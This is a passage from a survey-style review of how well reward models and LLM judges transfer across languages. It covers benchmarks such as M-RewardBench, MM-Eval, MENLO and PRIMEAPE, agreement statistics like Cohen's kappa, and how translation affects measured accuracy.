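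Hong and colleagues explain English's lead by what training does to the base model's internal representations. As a language model reads a text, it turns it into a long list of numbers, or vector, at each layer. They took the same passage in five languages and stacked the five vectors from the last layer as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how much it extends in each of five independent directions, with the largest first. They then computed

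f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

If the five vectors are identical, only σ₁ is above zero and f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles, f is 0.2. A rise in f after training means the vectors for the five languages have moved closer together, which the paper calls representation collapse. Training in English changed f least from its value in the base model, while training in Korean raised it most, especially in Llama.

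Hong and colleagues argue that a reward model generalizes better if training leaves the base model's knowledge intact. As evidence that this knowledge is worth keeping, they compared the lengths of the vectors that represent individual tokens. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, these lengths had similar distributions across the five languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were trained mainly on English, the distribution for English differed from the others.

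A model that represented a passage's meaning identically in every language would be ideal for transfer, but it would also have an f of 1. Because all five vectors come from the same passage, f can't distinguish this from a harmful loss of detail. Comparing vectors from different passages would help. The Korean training text was machine-translated, so it is also unclear whether Korean itself caused the change.

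The final experiment tested whether the accuracy gains produced better assistants. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and Qwen2.5-7B was then trained on these pairs with DPO. With GPT-4o as the only judge, the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. It beat the target-language reward model in three of the four languages and tied with it in Chinese.

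### How much of English's lead comes from translation

In this experiment, only the English reward model learned from original text. The other four learned from machine translations, so they may have done worse because of translation errors rather than anything about their languages. The large gap in reasoning fits this explanation, since translation can damage formulas and code.

The larger model's results cast doubt on whether English has a special role. At 7 billion parameters, the English-trained model's lead over the target-language models shrank to about a point, and in Spanish it reversed. The Spanish-trained model beat the English-trained one in three of the four languages, averaging 77.0% against 76.0%, despite learning from translated text. A stronger base model may be less affected by noisy training data. However, the gap on Chinese chat remained at 12.9 points.

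Collecting human preferences in other languages avoids the translation problem. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference's multilingual pairs did better than their English-trained model on one English test, as described above, but worse on another, JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%). It was trained on about a quarter as many pairs. In this case, transfer from other languages into English worked about as well as training on English. The two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts and annotators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

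Translation noise doesn't fully explain English's advantage either. Wu and colleagues had original human ratings in all six languages, and English was still usually the best source as judged by PaLM-2-L. The simplest explanation for both studies' results is that developers have more and cleaner data in English. Neither study shows that English would still be a better source than Spanish or Korean if the data in those languages were equally plentiful and carefully collected.

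### Low-resource languages

Neither founding study included a low-resource language. Wu and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for such languages, and later tests suggest that the warning was justified.

The worst results are in *RELIC* (2025), where Ghosal, Singh and colleagues tested two public reward models on the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English preference datasets into each language and checked the translations by hand. Over the 24 combinations of model, dataset and language, accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 62.5% and averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, the reward model scored the safe answer higher than the unsafe one in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one).

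Some of these datasets are hard in any language because people disagree about the labels. But on the safety dataset, the scores for safe and unsafe answers were clearly separated in English and Hindi and overlapped heavily in Bodo, so language must be a large part of the problem there. The reward models had some unused ability. Ghosal and colleagues preceded each question with selected examples of good and bad answers, mostly in related languages such as Hindi and Bengali. This raised one model's accuracy on the safety data in Santali from 43.8% to 67.9%, but choosing the examples required labelled answers in Santali.

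The Swahili results allow a direct comparison between transfer and training on translated data. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which estimate whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. They machine-translated English training data into six languages, including Swahili. Three assistants each wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the reward model chose the one with the highest average step score. The table gives the percentage of Swahili problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

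| Test and assistant | Swahili-trained | English-trained | Trained on all seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 36.0 | 27.2 | 33.2 |
| MGSM, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 50.4 | 59.6 |
| MGSM, DeepSeekMath 7B | 32.0 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| MATH500, DeepSeekMath 7B | 29.2 | 29.4 | 30.6 |

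On the Swahili version of MGSM, a set of school word problems, the English-trained reward model was 9 to 14 points behind the one trained on data translated into Swahili. In German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, where the base model was probably stronger, it was never more than 3.2 points behind on the same test. On MATH500 in Swahili, the two models were level. A likely reason is that these harder problems depend more on formulas, which a reward model can check without understanding much Swahili.

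Training on all seven languages recovered most of the loss in Swahili and sometimes helped in languages outside the training set. With Llama's solutions to MGSM, accuracy in Bengali rose from 39.6% with the English-trained model to 48.0%, although gains with the other two assistants were smaller. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning without a learned reward model. Across nine base models, training in one language improved results in others, but transfer was weaker for Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself helped more.

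These mathematics tests show little about style because the problems have right answers. *MENLO* (2025) comes closer to measuring it. The paper trained a small judge, Qwen3-4B, to assess whether answers in 47 language varieties read like a native speaker's. When trained only on English data, the judge did worse than the baseline. This fits the earlier argument about what English preference labels miss.

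The most favourable later result comes from *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2025). Gupta and Srikumar used two English-trained reward models to choose among up to 100 answers from six assistants in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse families. They tested open-ended questions in nine languages, including Punjabi and Telugu. With the better reward model, which had only 2 billion parameters, the chosen answers' win rate against a single answer exceeded their loss rate by more than 20 percentage points for every assistant, and by more than 35 for both Llama assistants.

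These averages include English and other well-resourced languages, and a Gemini model was the only judge. Gupta and Srikumar also tried choosing the answer that an ordinary language model scored as most predictable, without using a reward model. This helped on open-ended questions too, so part of the gain may come from avoiding garbled answers. On translated programming and mathematics questions, only the reward models helped consistently.

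Newer base models have improved results, at least on average. The English-trained reward model that Zhang and colleagues used, built on Qwen3-8B, beat the older models on M-RewardBench's 23 languages. This doesn't show whether a similar model would do better than chance in Bodo or Santali. None of the researchers in these later studies asked speakers of a low-resource language whether a transferred reward model had improved the answers they received.

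## How often evaluators pick the better answer on translated tests

The transfer experiments above mostly tested a reward model through the assistant it helped to produce. A more direct check is to measure an evaluator's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it picks the better of two answers. The results can be compared across languages if the pairs have the same content in every language. The best-known test of this kind is M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues published in October 2024.

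### How M-RewardBench was made

Gureja and colleagues started from RewardBench, the English test that Hong and colleagues also translated. Its 2,985 pairs, whose labels people had checked, fall into four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat (where the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one), safety and reasoning. The team translated the pairs into 23 languages with Google Translate, apparently counting Chinese twice, once for each script. People then checked the translations. The team removed prompts with several translation errors, prompts that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and some programming items that the translator handled badly. This left 2,869 pairs per language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the test as professionally translated by people, but the original paper says the translation was automatic.

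Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also chose between the two answers in a sample of pairs. They agreed with the English label 80 to 87% of the time at first, and 94 to 98% after the team refined the data. Most of the remaining disagreements were about safety, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels, so the higher agreement partly reflects a shared understanding of what the safety pairs test.

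A fifth category, not translated from RewardBench, has 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese. Human translators had rated each translation from 1 to 6. Each pair in the easy half contains the best and worst of five translations, and each pair in the hard half contains two from the middle.

### The 2024 results

LLM judges lost about 3 points of accuracy on average compared with English, while classifier reward models and implicit ones (those trained with DPO) lost more than 8. The largest drop was 6 points among judges and over 13 among the other two kinds. The table lists six of the ten best evaluators, with their average accuracy across languages and the change from English in each category.

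| Evaluator | Kind | Average accuracy | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5 | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | 76.6 | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2 | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 75.5 | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | 70.5 | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
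| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1 | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

The top ten evaluators lost an average of about 6 points each in chat, hard chat and safety on translated tests, and about 2 in reasoning. Almost all of the chat loss came from the three evaluators that aren't judges, since no judge lost as much as 3 points there. Reasoning scores probably fell less because translation leaves code and formulas mostly unchanged.

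An evaluator can lose little accuracy outside English and still be inaccurate, so these results alone don't show that a developer should use a judge. The classifier URM is built on Llama 3.1 8B. When Gureja and colleagues used the ordinary chat version of that model as a judge, it averaged 63.8%, more than 12 points below URM. URM was ahead in every language except Hebrew, where the two were level. Many of the judges with the smallest drops were also much larger than the classifiers, or came from companies that don't publish their models' sizes.

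Some averages also hide large differences between languages. The classifier Tülu 2.5 13B scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, not far above guessing. GPT-4 Turbo varied much less, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French.

Gureja and colleagues found that evaluators did better in languages with more data. Averaged over all evaluators, scores were highest in Portuguese, about six points above the lowest-scoring language. But Indonesian, which they class as medium-resource, averaged about four points higher than either Persian or Hindi, which they class as high-resource. Indonesian uses the Latin script, and evaluators did best on Latin and Cyrillic. The test covers too few languages to separate the effect of script from the effect of data, and it includes none that the paper classes as low-resource.

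Some of the drop from English may come from the translations rather than the evaluators. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google's translations with those of a weaker open model, NLLB 3.3B, scores fell by a further 1 to 3 points (GPT-4 Turbo went from 83.5% to 81.2%). They didn't try human translations, so nobody knows how much Google's errors had already lowered scores.

GPT-4o scored highest on the translation pairs, at 82.5%. When the translation was from English to German, it picked the better one in 95% of the easy pairs but only 61% of the hard ones. Each of those two figures comes from 100 pairs, so the 61% could be off by nearly 10 points.

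### Why a small drop can hide many changed verdicts

Accuracy falls by the number of verdicts that go from right to wrong, minus the number that go from wrong to right. The two can both be large and nearly cancel. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs in English and again in Hindi, with these invented results:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong in English | 70 | 130 |

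The judge picks the better answer 80% of the time in English and 77% of the time in Hindi, but its choice differs between the two languages on 170 of the 1,000 pairs. With the same two accuracies, that number could have been anywhere from 30 to 430.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to measure this. It compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

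A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the example, P_o is 0.83. Two independent sets of verdicts with the same accuracies would agree with probability P_e = 0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.66. Kappa is therefore about 0.50, which sounds much worse than the same judge's 3-point drop in accuracy.

Gureja and colleagues computed kappa between each evaluator's English verdicts and its verdicts in every other language. None reached full agreement, and the most accurate evaluators weren't always the most consistent. For example, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B but less consistent with its English verdicts. Most of the disagreement was in chat, where there is often no checkable right answer.

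A developer who uses the judge to label pairs in English and Hindi would train the two assistants toward opposite answers on 17% of the prompts in the example, even though the benchmark shows a minor loss. Some of these reversals would happen without translation, because a judge's verdict can change when someone repeats a question or swaps the order of the answers. A fair count therefore needs a second English run as a baseline, along with individual verdicts, which M-RewardBench doesn't publish. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) had to collect new scores for 1,500 pairs in each of seven languages, which took 105,000 calls and cost about $195.

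### MM-Eval and the middling scores

*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, October 2024) uses pairs assembled separately for each language instead of translating one English test. It covers 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, and its five main categories hold 4,981 pairs. Two of these categories are about language itself. One asks about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, and the other pairs good answers with copies in which GPT-4o replaced random words with words from another language.

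Twelve evaluators averaged 68.9%. The best was a classifier, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, at 82.1%, well ahead of GPT-4 at 74.6%. This apparent reversal of M-RewardBench's finding comes from the safety category, where the better answer refuses a toxic request and the worse one complies. GPT-4 chose correctly only 42.6% of the time in that category, against 83.6% for Skywork. Without safety, GPT-4 would average 82.6% and Skywork 81.2%, so the overall ranking depends heavily on how much weight a user gives to refusals.

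Evaluators' accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on the language questions and 18.4% lower on safety, but higher in mathematics. Son and colleagues think accuracy rose in mathematics because a language model wrote the wrong solutions, and wrote them so badly in low-resource languages that they were easy to spot. The test items also differ between languages, so the drops in language and safety may partly reflect harder questions.

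One extra category avoids this problem, because it uses the same material in 122 languages. The evaluator sees a request for an example of a reading test. The good answer is a real one, and the bad answer mixes a passage, a question and answer choices from unrelated tests. This is deliberately easy. Son and colleagues compared the scores that three evaluators gave and found that in languages with less data, good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher, so that both drifted toward the middle. To measure the effect, they took the gap ΔS between the average good and bad scores in each of N languages and computed

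LDI = (1/N) Σ_i ΔS_i / max ΔS.

An LDI (Language Discrimination Index) of 1 means that the gap is equally wide in every language. GPT-4 scored 0.85, the judge Prometheus 2 scored 0.59, and a smaller Skywork reward model scored 0.56. The Skywork model's gap in an average language was a little over half as wide as in its best language.

Son and colleagues read Prometheus 2's explanations and found that it often described flaws or strengths that weren't in the answer, which lowered the scores of some good answers and raised those of some bad ones. At least in this model, these errors, rather than caution, made the average scores look moderate. The individual scores are more erratic than in English.

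### Judging single answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They ran five judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B) on five tasks with parallel data, covering 25 languages in all. The judges saw one answer at a time and either marked it as correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's reference answer, so an ideal judge would have approved them all.

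The study treated each language as a rater and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea above to more than two raters. Other papers often cite its headline result, a mean kappa of about 0.3, as evidence that multilingual judges are unreliable. The values in its main results are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with English was higher for Spanish and German and close to zero in some cases, such as Llama's verdicts on mathematics in Telugu.

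The number needs care because all the answers are correct. GPT-3.5 approved 97.67% of the answers to reading questions. Two languages would then agree by chance with probability 0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954, which leaves almost no room for kappa to rise. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that two languages actually gave the same verdict on about 96% of items. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Judge and task | Answers approved | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
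|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| Aya Expanse 32B, school mathematics | 56.3% | 0.19 | 60% |

GPT-4o on summaries has the highest kappa in the study, yet its verdicts changed between languages five times as often as GPT-3.5's did on reading questions. The verdicts in the last two rows are inconsistent, but a mean kappa of 0.3 doesn't mean that most verdicts change between languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found kappas of 0.20 to 0.55 for its basic judge on six other parallel datasets, and also reported accuracy because a judge can be consistently wrong.

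Fu and Liu also tested ways to make grading more consistent. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 weren't reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions, but a more detailed grading guide didn't help. They recommend a majority vote among the three open models, which usually beat the least consistent of the three but beat the most consistent one in only two of ten settings.

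### How much the prompt matters

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) tests nine ways of instructing four open-weight judges across 27 languages, 18 of which it classes as low-resource, including Yoruba and Igbo. The study produced 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5, mostly for human-written reference answers. The paper notes that kappa drops sharply on such one-sided data even when raw agreement is high, which supports the caution about Fu and Liu's figure.

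The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompting strategy for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from particular combinations of the two, so a strategy that raises one judge's scores may lower another's. For example, writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores for the same answers fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba and 1.20 in Swahili.

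Bad prompts may partly explain Aya's loss in Yoruba, since native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some languages. They can't fully explain Aya's losses, because it also lost 1.19 points in Persian, where the prompts had been verified. Gemma's gain also looks less impressive because it scored far lower than the other judges with plain English instructions, and most alternatives brought its score close to theirs.

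The four judges didn't agree on which strategies give higher scores, either. The average rank correlation between judges was a moderate 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages and 0.04 for those in low-resource languages. On human-rated machine translations involving African languages, instructions in the target language gave Gemma its best correlation with the human ratings (0.46) and Aya its worst (0.22). A developer therefore can't assume a prompt that works for one judge will work for another, and needs some human ratings in the language to find out.

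### Judging answers about images

The newest large translated test includes images. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (unrelated to the 2023 work with the same main title), gave 22 vision-language models an image, a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better. The test covers M-RewardBench's languages plus Bengali and Kazakh, 25 in total including English. Gemini 3 Pro translated the text. One half of the test extends an English set that already had preference labels, and the other half, about charts, uses GPT-5's choices as the labels. The figures below are from the first half.

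GPT-5 picked the better answer 81.3% of the time on average and varied little by language, with 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8%, with 69.6% in English and 62.0% in Kazakh. Kazakh was the worst language for most of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a poor judge in every language, averaging 40.8% overall and 40.2% in English, so the paper's numbers don't support its warning that cheaper commercial models do far worse outside English.

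To find out how much the results depend on the translator, Laskar and colleagues translated the test again with two weaker Gemini models. Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. They take the judges' unchanged ranking as evidence that the differences between languages are genuine, but a bad translation could hurt every judge in Kazakh without changing their order. GPT-5's result is better evidence because it lost only about a point on the same Kazakh text, so the text must still have contained most of what a judge needs.

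The study also shows that verdicts can depend more on answer order outside English. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first or second, and Laskar and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when they swapped the order. The difference was 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages for the InternVL-3.5 family, 5.1 and 10.0 for Gemma 3, and 11.0 and 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. Their accuracy figures average over both orders, which is fair to the judges but hides the effect of order. A developer who runs each comparison only once doesn't average out this effect, so the verdicts are less stable.

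### Where current evaluators stand

The 2024 scores on M-RewardBench are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues ran three newer models on it in 2026 when choosing evaluators for their preference-tuning experiments:

| Evaluator | Kind | Average over 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge | 90.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Judge | 83.5% |
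| Magistral-Small-2509 | Judge | 78.9% |

The best open-weight judge makes a little over half as many errors as GPT-4 Turbo did. The classifier has improved even more, scoring 12 points higher than the best one from 2024 with a base model of about the same size. Zhang and colleagues don't give English scores, so it's unclear from these results whether the gap to English has closed. The classifier averaged 90.7% on six Western European languages and about 87.3% on the rest, while the Qwen judge's averages for the two groups differ by about half a point. Classifiers still seem to vary more by language than judges do, but by much less than in 2024.

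Scores on this test have little room to rise. Even after the refinement, native speakers disagreed with 2 to 6% of the labels in the languages they checked, so some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. The English originals have also been public since 2024, and newer models may have been trained on them.

Verdicts have also become more consistent across languages, at least in the strongest models. In a separate test, GPT-6.1 agreed with its own English verdicts 97.8% of the time. GPT-5 scored 81.3% on answers about images, the highest score in Laskar and colleagues' study. All the MM-Eval scores above are for models from 2024 or earlier, and MM-Eval is the test here that pairs good and bad answers in Swahili and Basque. A score of 90% on M-RewardBench is good evidence about Dutch or Vietnamese, but weak evidence about Yoruba, or about Bodo and Santali, where Ghosal and colleagues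 found reward models close to guessing.

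## Agreement with native speakers and what translated tests hide

M-RewardBench and similar tests mostly measure whether an evaluator agrees with labels that people attached to English text, but someone building an assistant for Yoruba speakers needs to know whether the evaluator agrees with Yoruba speakers. Two datasets of human judgments measure agreement with native speakers more directly. Evaluators do much worse on them than scores near 90% on translated pairs suggest, though both datasets also make the task harder by allowing ties.

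### Judging whether an answer sounds native

For *MENLO*, a team at Meta collected judgments in 47 language varieties, including Hindi written in Latin letters and several kinds of Spanish. Native speakers translated prompt templates and filled in local details such as holidays. One prompt is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Language models wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three people graded each answer from 1 to 5. The dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers with 81,014 annotations.

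Each prompt tests one of four dimensions: fluency (command of the language), tone (whether the answer is helpful and engaging), localized tone (local expressions and manners), or localized factuality (facts about the place). The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

Eight untrained judges then graded the answers in 1,766 held-out pairs. A judge's two grades imply that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with people on the outcome. Guessing at random among the three outcomes would give 33% agreement.

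| Judge | One answer at a time | Both answers together | Both together, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% | not trained |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% | not trained |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2% | 56.3% | 62.6% |

Showing both answers together helped every judge more than giving it three graded examples did. The last column shows results after reinforcement learning on the human grades. The reward was one point for each grade that exactly matched the human one, half a point for a grade one step off, and another point for the right outcome. The paper describes the trained Llama 4 Scout as on par with human annotators, but its outcome differed from theirs on 37% of the pairs.

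Local facts were the hardest dimension. The paper measures this with macro-F1, which needs a short explanation. For a single grade, take the share of the judge's uses of it that were right (precision, P) and the share of answers deserving it that received it (recall, R). Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average over all the grades. A judge that always gives the commonest grade therefore scores badly. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 43.1 on tone and 22.5 on localized factuality. Training added up to 3.8 points on tone but at most 0.6 on localized factuality, probably because grades alone don't teach a model what people cook for a holiday in Romania.

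The trained Qwen3-4B matched people on 82.1% of pairs in Turkish and 37.9% in Bengali, a gap of 44 points. But each variety has only about 38 test pairs, so chance alone would put the best and worst of the 47 results roughly 35 points apart even if the judge were equally good in every variety. The ranking of languages is therefore weak evidence of where the judge performs poorly.

The team tuned an assistant using the trained Qwen3-4B judge as a reward model, then asked people and the trained Llama 4 Scout judge to compare the assistant's answers from before and after. In ten of the better-resourced varieties, people preferred the tuned answers in 55.7% of comparisons and the old ones in 35.2%, while the Scout judge preferred the tuned answers in 69.7% and the old ones in 9.6%. On the five-point scale, the gain was 0.36 according to people and 0.86 according to the Scout judge. The Scout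 judge correctly detected an improvement but estimated it at more than twice the size people did. The human comparison was not repeated in the remaining varieties, where developers would depend most on the judge.

### Seven languages and five criteria

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare answers separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They translated 20 English instructions by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction in the target language, giving ten pairs of answers per instruction. For each criterion, an annotator chose one answer or a tie and wrote a short reason. The dataset has 2,205 pairs, including a larger English part and excluding the examples that annotators rejected.

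Twelve judges, none newer than GPT-5, then gave verdicts on the same pairs. The macro-F1 scores in the table are averaged over the five criteria, and the possible labels are "first", "second" and "tie".

| Language | Pairs | Macro-F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Macro-F1, average judge | Usable verdicts | Human ties on naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 42.5 | 32.2 | 86.1% | 46.5% |
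| French | 103 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Hindi | 200 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 92.3% | 2.5% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 44.4 | 35.1 | 92.0% | 24.7% |
| Spanish | 86 | 48.1 | 37.4 | 96.8% | 12.8% |
| Urdu | 200 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 93.9% | 41.0% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 49.7 | 31.4 | 73.3% | 15.5% |

Yoruba has the lowest average, but much of that is due to the small judges. Phi-4-mini produced a usable verdict only 1.9% of the time in Yoruba, and Llama 3.1 8B 12.9%. Without these two and Qwen2.5-7B, the average is 38.6 in Yoruba and 37.4 in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people more in Yoruba than in English. But a developer who can only afford a small open model may not be able to use it to judge Yoruba at all.

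The last column is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of languages. It is hard to believe that French speakers find nearly all text equally natural while Hindi speakers almost never do. Fifteen annotators covered all seven languages and only one person labelled each pair, so individual annotators' habits could easily produce such differences. Judges call ties far less often than people, which probably raises their agreement in Hindi and lowers it in French. The best judge scored 32.9 on French naturalness, while calling every pair a tie would have scored 48.8. On safety in Yoruba, annotators saw a tie in 92.5% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models almost always picked a winner and agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time.

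Because each pair has only one label, it is also unknown how often a second speaker would have agreed, and so what a good score would be. But the judges' mistakes don't appear to be just random. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (an average kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave another. A majority vote can't correct errors that the voters share, and the vote of these five scored 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that speakers of the language would agree with them.

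### Length, family and explanations

Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. On average, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and annotators 60.2%. The gap was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but in Hindi and Yoruba the judges chose the longer answer slightly less often than the annotators did. Hindi annotators preferred the longer answer 77% of the time, which left the judges little room to exceed them. On overall quality, the gap disappeared when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length and reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also contain more, so some of the gap may be a preference for detail.

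To measure favouritism, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often a judge preferred answers from its own model family than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. Nine of twelve combinations came out between 5.2 and 11.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, all in languages other than English, by 7.6 points, but Llama 3.3 70B marked its own answers down by 3.2 points. The pooled figures don't show whether favouritism is stronger in some languages, but it is harder to avoid in a language that only a few models can write, because the judge and the assistant are more likely to come from the same family.

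In PRIMEAPE, asking judges for their reasons mostly didn't expose bad verdicts, because the explanations were usually consistent with those verdicts. Annotators in English, Norwegian and Urdu read the judges' explanations without seeing the answers and said which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, the explanation supported the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the human label in 2%. Asking for reasons didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. It raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points when a judge assessed all five criteria at once and lowered it by 1.5 points when the judge assessed them one at a time.

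Nobody ran this check in Yoruba. The researchers also used an automatic tool to identify which answer an explanation favoured, but for explanations people wrote in Yoruba, it matched the writer's choice only 56% of the time. Thirteen of these explanations said the second answer was best in every respect, and the tool classified all thirteen as favouring the first.

### When a language model translates the test

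Human judgments are expensive, so most multilingual tests will continue to be translations. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of translator can change the result a great deal. The study covered 25 decision models, which are language models tuned to return a probability for each option instead of text. The models answered the same items in English, in the original human translation and in a new translation by a language model. The items came from Belebele, which asks questions about short passages, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

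| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were individually statistically significant. Using the language model's translation removed about three quarters of the accuracy gap with English on Belebele and three fifths on XNLI. In Tamil, the gap on Belebele fell from 15.3 points to 6.2.

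Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording, which makes it easier for models to understand. Another possibility is that a human translator who rephrases freely may sometimes change which answer is correct, so that a model loses points unfairly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, a gap measured on translated items depends partly on the translator. If the first is right, a test translated by a language model will also understate the gap on text that users write themselves.

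The rest of their data fits this pattern, although it mixes different tasks and languages. On a paraphrase recognition test, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations. It fell by at most 1.5 points in the nine with translations by a language model, even though these included Swahili and Thai. On safety tasks, the models lost 15 points in Swahili and only 5 in Tamil, but people translated the Swahili toxicity items, while a language model translated the Tamil ones. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that content filters work well in Tamil.

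This evidence comes from two tests and one translation model, and none of the systems was a reward model. Still, it suggests that GPT-5's true loss in Kazakh on the image test by Laskar and colleagues could be larger than the small loss reported, because a language model translated that test too. The effect on M-RewardBench is less clear because it was translated with Google Translate. In Du and colleagues' data, items that other researchers had machine-translated showed a larger drop (5.3 points) than human translations (4.1), perhaps because of translation errors. So a translated test can make the gap look too small or too large, and a developer needs at least a sample of text by native speakers to find out which.

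### How often judges go unchecked

Researchers often use LLM judges without comparing them with people or trusted labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 33 that used an LLM judge in multilingual or low-resource work. Of these, 23 made the comparison in at least one language, eight reported no such check, and two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself.

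Checking a judge in only one language is a weak test. One paper built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such judges were already the best studied. Of the eight papers without any check, three used judges in low-resource languages. One graded Nepali with GPT-4o alone, citing earlier work on the model's range of languages as justification. Another treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, as the correct labels, so any systematic error by the judge became part of the standard for everyone else.

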